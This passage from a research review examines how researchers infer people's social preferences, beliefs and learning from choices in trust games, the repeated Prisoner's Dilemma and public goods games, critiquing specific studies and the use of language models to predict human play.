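In 2018, Hula and colleagues reanalyzed data from 93 of these pairs and added two features to the model. Some investors seemed to regard part of their 20 units as theirs to keep, whatever the trustee did, so one feature multiplies the value of kept money by a factor between 0.4 and 1.8. They call this factor risk aversion.

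The other feature is the irritation described earlier. Each player has an irritability between 0 and 1. When the partner makes a worse move than expected, the model adds that amount to the weight on an "irritated" way of playing, in which the player feels no guilt, plans no further than the current round and ignores everything learned about the partner. When the partner makes a better move than expected, the model subtracts the same amount. In the pair whose investor twice cut the investment to zero, the new model reproduced the cuts in 43% and 53% of simulated games, up from 11% and 13.5%.

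The table shows the typical probability that each version gave to the option the player actually chose.

| What the model includes | Numbers per player | Investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, reasoning level, planning horizon | 3 | 27% | 32% |
| The same, plus β and risk aversion | 5 | 38% | 39% |
| The same, plus irritability and beliefs about the partner's irritability | 7 | 43% | 47% |

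Average guilt was 0.32 among trustees with borderline personality disorder and 0.49 among the comparison group. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) before any correction for multiple comparisons.

Adding parameters always improves the fit to the choices used to estimate them, so the improvement in fit is less impressive than it looks. Hula and colleagues find it uncomfortable to use "7 parameters to account for the 10 choices" of each player. Their statistical tests favoured the full model, and so did a small-sample version of the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and that version adds about 0.5 to a player's score for each parameter, while the standard version adds 2.3. Under the standard version, the five-parameter model would score best for investors and the three-parameter model for trustees.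 The full model would score slightly worse than guessing for investors, at 32.9 against 32.2.

Different combinations of parameters can also produce nearly the same values. An investor who keeps all 20 units values them at 20 if she is purely selfish, and at 19.2 if she has a risk aversion of 1.6 and a guilt of 0.4. Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange*, fitted the seven-parameter model to 784 young investors and found that people with high estimates of risk aversion tended to have high estimates of guilt too. Cautious people may really feel more guilt, but the correlation could also arise because the two parameters partly cancel. In simulations, the researchers usually recovered risk aversion to within one step of the true value, but they say the reliability of such tasks still needs to be established.

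### Moving the model to the Prisoner's Dilemma

The framework transfers easily to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which Hula, Montague and Dayan list among the games it covers. The calculation is much smaller than in their trust game. A round has four outcomes, so a ten-round game has about a million possible courses, and a computer can go through them all without sampling. Their trust-game players could learn only about the partner's guilt, because learning about the partner's reasoning level and horizon as well was too hard to compute. They suggest letting players learn about all three in a simpler game, and the Prisoner's Dilemma would be a natural choice.

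Some details would have to change for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, half of the reasoning levels add nothing new, because the trustee moves second and a simple investor does not react to the past. Ana and Ben move at the same time, so each level needs its own calculation. The guilt values also need changing, because with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a guilt of 0.4 is exactly the threshold for returning cooperation, which makes it a poor choice for a typical type. Envy should be added back, because it affects how much trust a player needs. Risk aversion in the sense of valuing kept money has no obvious counterpart, since neither player has anything to keep.

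The level-0 model also describes people poorly in this game. Hula, Montague and Dayan prove that a level-0 player's Q-values depend on how often each combination of moves has occurred, but not on the order. She would treat Ben the same whether he defected five times and then cooperated five times or did the reverse, provided each combination of their moves occurred equally often in both cases. People respond strongly to the last move, so a useful model has to start at level 1 or add something like irritation.

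The encouraging recovery results do not transfer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ten choices among five options can carry at most 23 bits of information, while ten choices between cooperating and defecting can carry at most 10. If seven parameters are too many for a ten-round trust game, even three may be too many for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A researcher would need to repeat the recovery test with simulated players in the exact game being studied, and would probably need to observe each person with several partners.

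### What a learner gives away

Learning does not always make inference harder. In the earlier example where Ana is at first 90% sure that Ben reciprocates, she has good reason to cooperate in the opening rounds whether she is selfish or kind. Once she realises that he always defects, a selfish Ana stops cooperating, while an Ana with λ = 1 continues. An observer can therefore learn more about her preferences from whether she stops than from her opening moves, but only by modelling what she has learned.

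*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies this effect in simulations. The simulated learner starts with every Q-value at zero, updates the values after each attempt and chooses actions by the softmax rule. The paper compares this learner with a demonstrator who already knows the environment and follows a fixed softmax policy.

In their simplest example, a demonstrator chooses between two actions, each of which produces either an apple or a banana. If both actions produce each fruit half the time, an expert who knows this chooses at random and reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who likes apples repeats an action that produced an apple and switches after a banana, which reveals the preference. When one action reliably produces apples and the other reliably produces bananas, the expert's choices are more informative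 than the learner's.

They also built four reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping, so an expert behaves the same way under all of them. The observer therefore learned nothing from the expert about which reward was the true one, but it was almost certain after watching 500 attempts by a learner with β = 5.

The earlier example of Ana shows why. She feels discomfort worth 2.7 points when she defects and relief worth 3 points a round later, and the two cancel out. Suppose she learns by trial and error and has so far tried each move once, with Ben cooperating both times. Her estimates don't yet include the relief, so she values defecting at 2.3 and cooperating at 3. A selfish learner would value them at 5 and 3. With β = 1, Ana would defect next time in 33% of cases and the selfish learner in 88%. The difference fades as they learn, so a researcher who discards the practice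 rounds loses this evidence.

In a small grid world with 25 possible rewards, the learner was more informative than the expert when choices were noisy (β = 2), and less informative when they were reliable (β = 10). When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, the probability of the true reward barely rose above its starting value of 4%, even after 181 attempts. When the observer allowed for learning but had the details somewhat wrong, that probability still reached at least 20% over a wide range of assumed learning rules.

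All of this depends on knowing roughly how the demonstrator learns. Giles and Chan tested no people and say their model may not describe human learning well. People in the Prisoner's Dilemma also read the payoff table before they start, so they mostly have to learn how their partner behaves.

### What can be guaranteed

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) examines what an observer can be sure of when watching a learner. The learner sees the rewards and improves over time, while the observer sees only the situations and the actions. What the observer can be sure of depends on what they may assume about the learner.

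The weaker assumption is "no regret", meaning the learner's average shortfall compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. In a repeated game, that shortfall depends on whether the other player's moves are held fixed. If we hold Ben's moves fixed, Ana would always have earned more by defecting, even when he was playing tit-for-tat. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a version that replays the whole game under the alternative policy, so it includes Ben's retaliation.

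With a no-regret learner, the observer can find rewards whose best policy does nearly as well as the learner. In each situation, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's most recent action there and 0 to every other action. This only copies the learner's behavior and doesn't reveal how much the learner prefers one action to another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. A learner who always picks the same action may love it or be indifferent between all the actions, with zero regret either way. Ana's ten cooperative moves likewise wouldn't show whether she prefers cooperating or is indifferent.

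The stronger assumption is that the learner follows the softmax rule and that their value estimates approach the true values fast enough. The observer can then estimate the relative values of the actions in a situation by counting how often the learner takes each one, taking logarithms of the frequencies and dividing by β. If Ana cooperates 67% of the time after mutual cooperation and β is 1, cooperating there is worth log(0.67/0.33) = 0.7 more to her than defecting. When the learner improves at a standard rate, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

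This guarantee has conditions that a short Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet. The observer must know β and must have seen every action in the situation at least once, so ten rounds of unbroken cooperation produce no estimate. The environment must also stay the same while the learner learns, which fails if Ben is learning about Ana. The error bound is also loose when one action is rare. In games with several states, the method recovers Q-values rather than rewards, so the observer still has to separate altruism from patience and from beliefs about the partner.

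Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether an observer of a softmax learner can also guarantee a close match to the learner's eventual choice probabilities. They also note that people may never reach the perfect estimates that their softmax learner must reach in the long run.

### False beliefs and temptation

Some mistakes persist because they come from the way a person plans. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer preferences together with false beliefs and one planning bias, hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. They may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

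The same reversal can occur in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection gains Ana 2 points now and loses her 3 in the next round. With k = 1, the loss feels like 1.5 points, so she defects. But when she thinks about a round two steps away, the gain feels like 0.67 points and the loss like 0.75, so she intends to cooperate then. Evans and colleagues would call her "naive" if she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, and "sophisticated" if she does. A sophisticated Ana might welcome a way to commit herself in advance.

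In their examples, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. The person sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Someone who reliably planned well and wanted doughnuts would have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. Under the model, this means the person is either very careless or naive, and if naive, likes the café better on reflection but gives in to temptation. If the person might also have the wrong information, there are other possible explanations, such as not knowing about the nearer branch.

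In another test, the person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% judged that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That result is also compatible with an even split, so it is better evidence that people found the case ambiguous than that they agreed with the model. Agreement with human judges also wouldn't prove that the model was right about the person's preferences.

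The general method is useful for the Prisoner's Dilemma because it puts a prior on players' beliefs and biases and infers them together with the reward. False beliefs seem more important to include than temptation. Laboratory rounds take seconds and players usually collect their money at the end, so there is little reason to expect strong temptation from one round to the next.

### How much realism can the data support?

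Each addition describes something people really do, but gives the observer another way to explain the same moves. Suppose Ana believes that Ben answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers a defection by defecting with probability p. If she does best by always cooperating, the gap between her Q-values after mutual cooperation is

3λ − 2 + pγ(3 − 2λ)

Here p and γ appear only as a product, so halving Ana's belief that Ben will retaliate has the same effect as halving her patience. The two Anas compared earlier, the selfish one who is sure Ben will retaliate and the one with λ = 0.9 who expects no retaliation, both have a gap of 0.7. With γ = 0.9, so does an Ana with λ = 0.64 who thinks retaliation is 50% likely. The basic method assumes that Ana knows Ben's strategy, which leaves only one of these explanations. A method that also infers p keeps all three and weights them by their prior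 probabilities.

The wider posterior is still an improvement, because the researcher no longer mistakes an assumption about beliefs for a discovery about values. But it helps to estimate the extra quantities from data other than the same ten moves. A researcher can estimate a single rate of belief revision for the whole population and let only λ vary freely between players. The model should include reasoning levels and irritability only if they help predict choices not used to fit it.

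The most direct remedy is to ask players what they expect. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) describes two people who both chose to defect in every round. One was certain that their opponent would do the same. The second thought this 50% likely, and otherwise expected a form of tit-for-tat. Because they made the same choices, the difference in their beliefs could be found only by asking. Researchers working with old records cannot ask, so they have to estimate players' beliefs from similar experiments or treat them as uncertain.

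## What have studies of human play inferred?

*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for strategy extraction* (Cami, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) applied the Bayesian method to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It is a three-page thesis abstract, and only its bibliographic record seems to be available online, so this report cannot describe its data or results.

Other researchers have estimated rewards from people's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods games and a cooperative video game. They mostly looked for the single best-fitting reward function instead of calculating a posterior, but they had the same difficulty separating people's values from their expectations and planning.

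### A bonus for cooperation, with learned expectations

Adolescents tend to cooperate less than adults in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A common explanation is that they are worse at judging what other people will do. *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by estimating players' expectations separately from their values.

The participants were 127 high-school students aged 14 to 17 and 134 adults aged 18 to 30, all from the Beijing area. Each played 120 rounds without knowing how long the game would last. Mutual cooperation earned each player 4 tokens and mutual defection 2. A player who defected on a cooperator got 6, and the cooperator got nothing. The researchers told participants that their partner was another person in the laboratory, but it was a program. In one half of the game, the program cooperated in 78% of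 rounds. In the other half, it played three blocks of 20 rounds, cooperating 20% of the time in the first, 80% in the second and 20% in the third.

The program ignored the participant's moves, so always defecting earned 2 tokens more per round than always cooperating. The researchers paid one yuan per token for a tenth of the rounds, which made this difference worth 24 yuan over the whole game.

Adolescents cooperated less than adults. The gap was clear after the partner had cooperated but narrowly missed statistical significance after the partner had defected. Adults also cooperated more after the partner had cooperated three times in a row than after the partner had cooperated once, while adolescents showed no significant increase.

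Wu and colleagues first compared five models of how people chose. The simplest gave each person a fixed chance of cooperating. In the others, players repeated moves that had paid well, learned the value of each move from the tokens it brought, disliked unequal outcomes, or received a bonus ω from mutual cooperation. The bonus model did best, so the researchers combined it with three ways of learning what to expect from the partner. In the version that fitted best, a player has an expectation p, the probability that the partner will cooperate. After each round it changes as follows:

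- If the partner cooperates, p rises by α₊ × (1 − p).
- If the partner defects, p falls by α₋ × p.

The two learning rates, α₊ and α₋, let a player react more strongly to good news than to bad, or the reverse. Cooperating is worth p(4 + ω) and defecting is worth 4p + 2, so the difference is pω − 2. The softmax rule converts this difference into a probability of cooperating.

Suppose Ana starts with p = 0.5, and that α₊ = 0.3 and β = 1. If ω is 4, she cooperates 50% of the time at first, 65% after her partner cooperates once and 73% after her partner cooperates twice. If ω is 2, the figures are 27%, 33% and 38%. Her expectations are the same in both cases, but she responds about half as much to her partner's cooperation when ω is 2.

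Adolescents had a lower average ω than adults, and ω rose slightly with age (a correlation of 0.20). They also had a higher α₊ and a lower α₋, but their expectations did not differ significantly from those of adults. Participants also rated the partner's cooperativeness every 15 rounds, which gave evidence about expectations that did not come from their choices. These ratings did not differ significantly either. Wu and colleagues conclude that adolescents understood the partner about as well as adults did but cared less about returning cooperation.

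They also report that adults' "intrinsic reward for reciprocity" grew as the partner kept cooperating, but adolescents' did not. This reward is p multiplied by ω, and the model gives each person one ω for the whole game, so the reward can grow only if p does. When ω is smaller, the same rise in p raises the reward less, as in Ana's case. The result therefore doesn't show that adults came to value cooperation more during the game.

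The researchers tested the method on simulated players. It distinguished the winning model from its rivals, and they also checked whether it recovered the winning model's parameters. They did not test whether the model predicted choices left out of the fitting. After the game, participants completed a measure of social value orientation, which is meant to capture how much people care about others' outcomes. The article doesn't report whether people with a higher ω scored as more prosocial, which would have been the most direct check that ω measures a preference.

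### What else could the bonus be?

With these payoffs, a player who cooperates instead of defecting always loses 2 tokens and gives the partner 4 more. If she puts a fixed weight λ on the partner's tokens, her utility from cooperating minus her utility from defecting is 4λ − 2, whatever she expects the partner to do. Altruism alone therefore can't explain why people cooperated less after repeated defections, unless they were also considering future rounds.

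Guilt can explain these choices as well as a bonus for mutual cooperation can. A player who defects on a cooperator ends up 6 tokens ahead, so a guilt of g reduces the value of that outcome by 6g. If she feels no envy and expects her partner to cooperate with probability p, the value of cooperating minus that of defecting is 6gp − 2, the same as in the winning model with ω = 6g. Wu and colleagues did include a model with guilt and envy, but they added learning only to the bonus model. They fixed the expectation in the guilt and envy model at 0.5, so it predicted the same chance of cooperating in every round. Their comparison shows that expectations matter, but it doesn't establish whether people enjoy mutual cooperation or dislike exploiting someone.

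Once the model allows several motives, even an unlimited record of this game isn't enough to tell them apart. The four players in the table make identical choices. Each cooperates 20% of the time when she thinks the partner is 20% likely to cooperate, and 60% of the time when she thinks the partner is 80% likely to.

| Bonus (ω) | Guilt (g) | Envy (e) | Altruism (λ) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
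| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |

The changes in the partner's cooperation rate help because they show how Ana plays at different values of p. This is enough to separate ω from β if a bonus is her only unselfish motive. The experimenter would also have to vary the payoffs to separate a bonus from altruism. If the partner gained 8 tokens from her cooperation instead of 4, an altruist would cooperate more, while someone whose only unselfish motive is a bonus would cooperate at the same rate.

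Foresight is another possible explanation, since the model accounts for only the current round. Participants thought they had a human partner who would remember what they did. Suppose Ana is selfish and believes that her cooperation makes the partner 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate next time. The partner's cooperation is worth 4 tokens to her whatever she does, so with γ = 0.95 cooperating brings her 2.28 tokens in the next round, more than the 2 she gives up now. If she also expects the partner to cooperate 78% of the time, the model would infer a bonus of about 2.9 for her.

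In one of the rival models, players could believe that their own moves influenced the partner, but they still chose without looking ahead. So an adolescent who noticed that the partner never reacted, and stopped investing in the relationship, could look like someone who cared less about reciprocity. The ratings would not show the difference, because they measured how cooperative the partner seemed, not how responsive.

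The tokens may also have been worth more to the adolescents. The model measures ω in tokens, so if two people enjoy mutual cooperation equally but money matters twice as much to one of them, that person will have half the ω and twice the β. The adolescents did have a lower ω and a higher β, although the evidence for the difference in β is weak. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in financial independence. The adolescents put more weight on tokens relative to cooperation, but the reason might be the size of their allowance rather than their stage of development.

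### Can the reward itself change during a game?

In the winning model, a player's expectations change but her reward stays the same. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) lets the reward change from one round to the next. It analyses 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in earlier public goods experiments.

In each round of such a game, every player receives some tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player a fixed amount, less than one token, so contributing helps the group but loses the contributor money. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when there are two players, each must contribute everything or nothing, and the fixed amount is between half a token and one token. The groups in the data had between 3 and 100 members, and after each round each member saw only the average contribution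 of the others.

Hausladen and colleagues first used dynamic time warping to sort the players by the shape of their records. If Ana stops contributing in round three and Ben in round seven, a round-by-round comparison finds that they differ in four rounds. Dynamic time warping can match one of Ana's rounds with several of Ben's, so it lines up the two drops and treats the records as alike. The researchers applied it to both the players' own contributions and those of the rest of their group.

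The researchers chose six clusters for each game length. In the ten-round games, one cluster contained people who hardly ever contributed. Two contained steady contributors, one in cooperative groups and the other in less cooperative ones. People in the fourth cluster contributed a lot at first and then stopped abruptly, while those in the fifth reduced their contributions more gradually. In the last cluster, people's contributions rose and fell sharply.

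The clusters overlapped. About 27% of players were closer on average to another cluster than to their own, and the clusters accounted for only 30% of the variation in the records. Members of the cluster with jumping contributions were, on average, no closer to one another than to members of the nearest other cluster.

The second step was hierarchical inverse Q-learning, an algorithm that Zhu and colleagues published in 2024 and that researchers had used to study animal behaviour. Inverse Q-learning looks for the rewards that would lead a Q-learning algorithm to act as the person did. The hierarchical version allows more than one set of rewards and works as follows:

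1. The state is the others' average contribution, sorted into five bins, and the action is the player's own contribution, also in five bins.
2. An "intention" is a reward table with a number for each of the 25 combinations. With γ fixed at 0.99, each table implies Q-values and a chance of choosing each contribution.
3. After every round, the player keeps the current intention or changes to another, with probabilities that the algorithm estimates.
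4. The algorithm searches for the reward tables and switching probabilities that make the recorded contributions most probable. It then calculates how probable each intention was in each round.

The intention inferred from a single defection depends strongly on the switching probabilities. Suppose Ana contributes everything, then nothing, then everything again. A player with a cooperative intention contributes everything 90% of the time and nothing 10% of the time, and a defecting intention reverses these figures. If people keep the same intention from one round to the next 95% of the time, the chance that Ana had the defecting intention in the middle round is only 19%, so her defection was probably a slip. If they keep it only half the time, the chance is 90%.

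Hausladen and colleagues chose two intentions, which they labelled cooperative and defecting after looking at plots of the results. Their tests don't clearly support that number. The fit to held-out data kept improving up to five intentions, but the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, got worse with each added intention and so favoured just one. They chose two because the second intention improved the fit most and added the smallest penalty.

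They then looked for "switchers", whose contributions in one round hardly predicted those in the next and whose inferred intentions changed often. They applied these criteria to whole clusters, so everyone in a qualifying cluster counted as a switcher. In total, 628 people (21.4%) did. Switchers had a 39% to 48% chance of changing intention after a round, depending on the length of the game.

### A new intention or a missing state?

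Hausladen and colleagues argue that switching is a distinct way of making decisions, not noise. But if someone changes intention with a probability of one half, the intention in one round gives no information about the next. Such a player behaves exactly like someone with a fixed habit of contributing a lot half the time and a little the other half. The switchers' probability of changing was close to one half, so it is hard to tell from their records whether their values changed or they chose at random. In their supplement, Hausladen and colleagues themselves write that these players "alternate unpredictably between extreme actions".

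Group size is also a problem. Of the 628 switchers, 456 played seven-round games in groups of 10, 40 or 100. In the largest groups, the average contribution barely changed, so the state was almost the same in every round. That left little in the model except a change of intention to account for a change in someone's contribution. Switchers made up 41% of players in the seven-round games, 34% in the ten-round games, 10% in the twenty-round games and none in the thirty-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people settle down when they have more time, but group size also differed between these experiments, and some of the twenty-round games allowed players to punish one another.

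A missing state variable could produce a similar result even if the player is not choosing at random. Suppose Ana plays grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ben defects only in round four. If the state contains only Ben's last move, an observer would see Ana respond to his cooperation by cooperating early in the game and defecting later. The observer would have to conclude that her intention changed. If the state also recorded whether Ben had ever defected, the same rule and reward would explain all her moves. This may have happened with the people who stopped contributing abruptly, whom Hausladen and colleagues compare to grim-trigger players.

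A selfish player may also contribute early to keep others contributing and then stop near the end, without any change in what she wants. The model can't represent this because its state doesn't include the round number or how many rounds are left and its discount factor, γ = 0.99, treats the end as distant. The researchers argue that the discount factor captures the effect of game length, but they used the same value for games of seven and thirty rounds.

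A player's values might really change, for example when they lose patience with the group, but this seems less likely for people who reverse course almost every other round. Hausladen and colleagues describe the switchers as experimenting with strategies, which someone with a fixed reward might also do. Adding the player's own last contribution, the round number and a longer history to the state would help test these explanations. If inferred switching fell and predictions for new data improved, the missing variables would be a better explanation than changing values.

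The researchers tested predictions on choices held back from the fitting. The switchers in the ten-round games were harder to predict than the free riders, with average scores of −0.72 and −0.24, where zero would be perfect. But the researchers don't report whether the algorithm can recover known rewards and switching rates from simulated players, and they had no separate measure of what people intended. Montero-Porras and colleagues also clustered players before fitting a model with hidden states, but they avoided part of this problem by inferring only strategies, not rewards.

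### Does a learned reward carry over to a new situation?

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked whether a machine could learn how altruistic a group of people is and then act accordingly in a different task. They had 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The researchers expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier studies had described Latino culture as more collectivist.

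Each participant played three 60-second rounds. In the first and third, the participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk a long way to fetch them. The participant could leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this left less time to make soup. The other chef was a program that asked for help but never helped in return. Sharing was therefore clearer evidence of altruism than cooperation is in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating may benefit the player later. However, participants were paid the same regardless of how much soup they made, so those who helped lost points but no money.

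In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the groups overlapped a great deal. Women made up 52% of the Latino group and 78% of the White group, and Oliveira and colleagues list gender as another possible influence on sharing.

They used a maximum-entropy method to learn one reward function for each group. The data were 2,958 short records from the first round. Each record began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in a pot or left it for the other chef. A neural network turned 18 features of the situation, such as the player's position and who was holding an onion, into a reward. The algorithm adjusted the network until an agent trained on its rewards visited the same situations about as often as the people had.

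The researchers then examined how much individual features contributed to the learned rewards. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. These numbers resemble the altruism weight λ, but they measure the value of having a resource rather than the value of points.

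Oliveira and colleagues tested the rewards in six new kitchen layouts without further training. In all six, the reward learned from Latino participants placed a higher relative value on sharing. They then used a task with no kitchen, in which an agent with some money chooses at each step whether to keep it or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents have expenses of one or two units per step, and both occasionally receive a salary, which is always larger for the first agent. The agent trained on Latino data gave more often than the one trained on White data.

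This result shows that a programmer can reuse an inferred reward in another task, which would be impossible with a copied sequence of kitchen moves. It doesn't show that the people's altruism carries over. The researchers decided by hand that "other agent has onion" in the kitchen corresponded to "other agent has the resource" in the new task. They then gave the two agents the values 0.27 and 0.08, so the first predictably gave more. No people played the new layouts or the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues say that testing people on the donation task would be informative, and that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned.

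Some evidence suggests that a reward learned from the first round alone would have been out of date by the third round of the same game. In the second round, participants worked in the harder kitchen, and a randomly chosen half of them had a partner who shared onions. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about as much as before.

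### What the studies agree on

| | Wu and colleagues | Hausladen and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward for | each person | each cluster | each cultural group |
| Form of the reward | one bonus | two tables of 25 numbers | neural network with 18 inputs |
| Players plan ahead in the model | no | yes | yes |
| Tested recovery of known values | yes | not reported | not reported |
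| Tested predictions of people's unseen choices | no | yes | not reported |
| Compared with people's own reports | for expectations only | no | no |

In all three studies, many people responded to how others treated them. Participants in Beijing cooperated less after repeated defections, and the American cooks shared more after receiving help. In the public goods games, the correlation between a player's contributions and those of the group was 0.41 for non-switchers and 0.14 for switchers. A model with a fixed λ and fixed expectations would miss these responses.

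Wu and colleagues attribute the response to changing expectations, while Hausladen and colleagues attribute it partly to changing intentions. Expectations alone don't easily explain why the cooks became more generous, because the chef they helped in the third round still gave nothing back. The cooks may have come to value helping more, or learned from the second round that sharing was normal.

Differences between groups were small compared with differences between individuals. In the Beijing experiment, age accounted for about 4% of the variation in ω. Knowing that someone is 16 or Latino should therefore shift a prior only slightly, and the prior should stay wide enough for the person's own choices to change it.

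None of the three studies shows how much of the cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma comes from caring about the partner and how much from expecting a return. The trust-game models estimate guilt and planning together, and Villin and Dimitrakakis recovered simulated players' altruism by observing them in several groups. An experiment with people could combine these approaches and compare the inferred altruism with what each person gives away in a separate task.

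## Does an inferred reward predict people better than copying them?

An inferred reward should remain useful when the game changes, even though a copied rule may not. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* makes the same case for artificial players, but a programmer chooses those players' preferences. A researcher has to estimate a real person's preferences. Copying people's behavior might predict them better, since it doesn't rely on a theory of their motives that could be wrong.

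### Predicting the next move

*Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) combines 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its model consists of two logistic regressions, formulas that turn a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The first predicts a player's opening move from features of the game, such as the payoffs and the expected length. The second predicts later moves from the same features plus the round number and both players' previous moves. The model contains no reward or planning. Nay and Vorobeychik tested it by leaving out one version of the game at a time, fitting the model to the other 29 and predicting the choices in the missing one.

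| Model | Correct in the first round | Correct in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The two regressions | 68% | 86% |
| Average cooperation rate | 48% | 62% |
| Learning from payoffs | 48% | 62% |

This model is also a clone, but it is more capable than the clone of Ana that kept cooperating when the game became shorter. Its inputs include the payoffs and the expected length, so its predictions change with the game. If a new game resembles some of the 30 games in the data, the model can predict how people will play it without estimating what they want.

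The third row is a standard learning model, in which players come to favour moves that earn more points. It has more psychological structure than the regressions, yet it predicted no better than the average cooperation rate. Nay and Vorobeychik point out that it could use the payoffs but not the other features of the game, so its failure is weak evidence about models that infer a reward and plan ahead.

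The 86% is also less impressive than it looks, because the best predictor of a player's move was their own previous move. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) studied a larger collection of games and found that only about 14% of observations followed a round in which the two players had made different moves. In their simplified description, players repeat their move if both made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise cooperate about a third of the time. If people played exactly like this, a rule that always repeated the player's last move would be right 93% of the time, even though it would never predict a change.

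*Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2020) is one of two later studies that used Nay and Vorobeychik's data. It rewarded learning algorithms for choosing the same move as the person, training them on 8,000 records of nine moves and testing them on another 257. People's cooperation fell from about 70% to 40% over the nine rounds. Simple algorithms that ignore earlier rounds matched people best, while the reinforcement-learning algorithms ended up always defecting.

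The researchers suggest that people may ignore the context too. That is hard to believe, given how informative both players' last moves were in the regressions. The test compared cooperation rates over time, and an algorithm can match a falling average without predicting who will defect. The researchers point out that two algorithms that chose at random throughout also had low errors.

In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022) then trained a small network with a memory of earlier rounds. Its mean squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a standard time-series model and 0.75 for Nay and Vorobeychik's regression. If each prediction is either "cooperate" or "defect", an error of 0.75 means being wrong three times out of four. The regression originally achieved 86% accuracy, so the researchers probably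 didn't reproduce it fairly. They also split the records at random, so the network was tested on games that other people had played in its training data.

These studies are now mostly of historical interest, but they still show that next-move accuracy in familiar games mainly measures how well a model predicts that people will repeat their earlier behavior.

### Language models as copies of people

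*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained to copy human choices. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, trained further on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far.

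For participants left out of the training, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice they made, compared with 57% for established cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. However, each cognitive model used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to each participant's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, since researchers usually fit them to each person separately.

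Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on repeated games that weren't in its training data. They report that it predicted people's choices well there too, but they didn't compare it with a model that infers social preferences.

Namazova and colleagues also had Centaur make a whole series of choices based only on its own earlier ones. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. People switch after several trials, but in some runs Centaur kept choosing the old option until the end. Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations in other tasks and found behaviour much like people's. The two groups disagree about one task they both tested, partly because they looked at different measures. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model could likewise predict each next move well and still get the course of a whole game wrong, for example by never starting to defect.

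Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) accepts that such models may predict behaviour in experiments more and more accurately, but denies that this leads to a general theory of cognition. This objection matters less if the goal is only to predict Ana's next move.

How well a language model predicts people also depends on how it was trained. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. One model in each pair had only learned to continue text, while the other had also been trained to be helpful and acceptable to users. The data on repeated games came from 195 people who played ten rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and of a coordination game. In these repeated games, the model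 without the extra training predicted people's choices better in 81 of 94 usable comparisons, although the advantage was typically small. In games played only once, the model with the extra training predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues think that the later training moves predictions towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. Such predictions work reasonably well for a single round, but in a repeated game people retaliate, forgive and build reputations. A researcher who asks an ordinary chatbot how Ana will play may therefore get a worse prediction than the model would have given before that training.

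### Do the copies notice a new partner?

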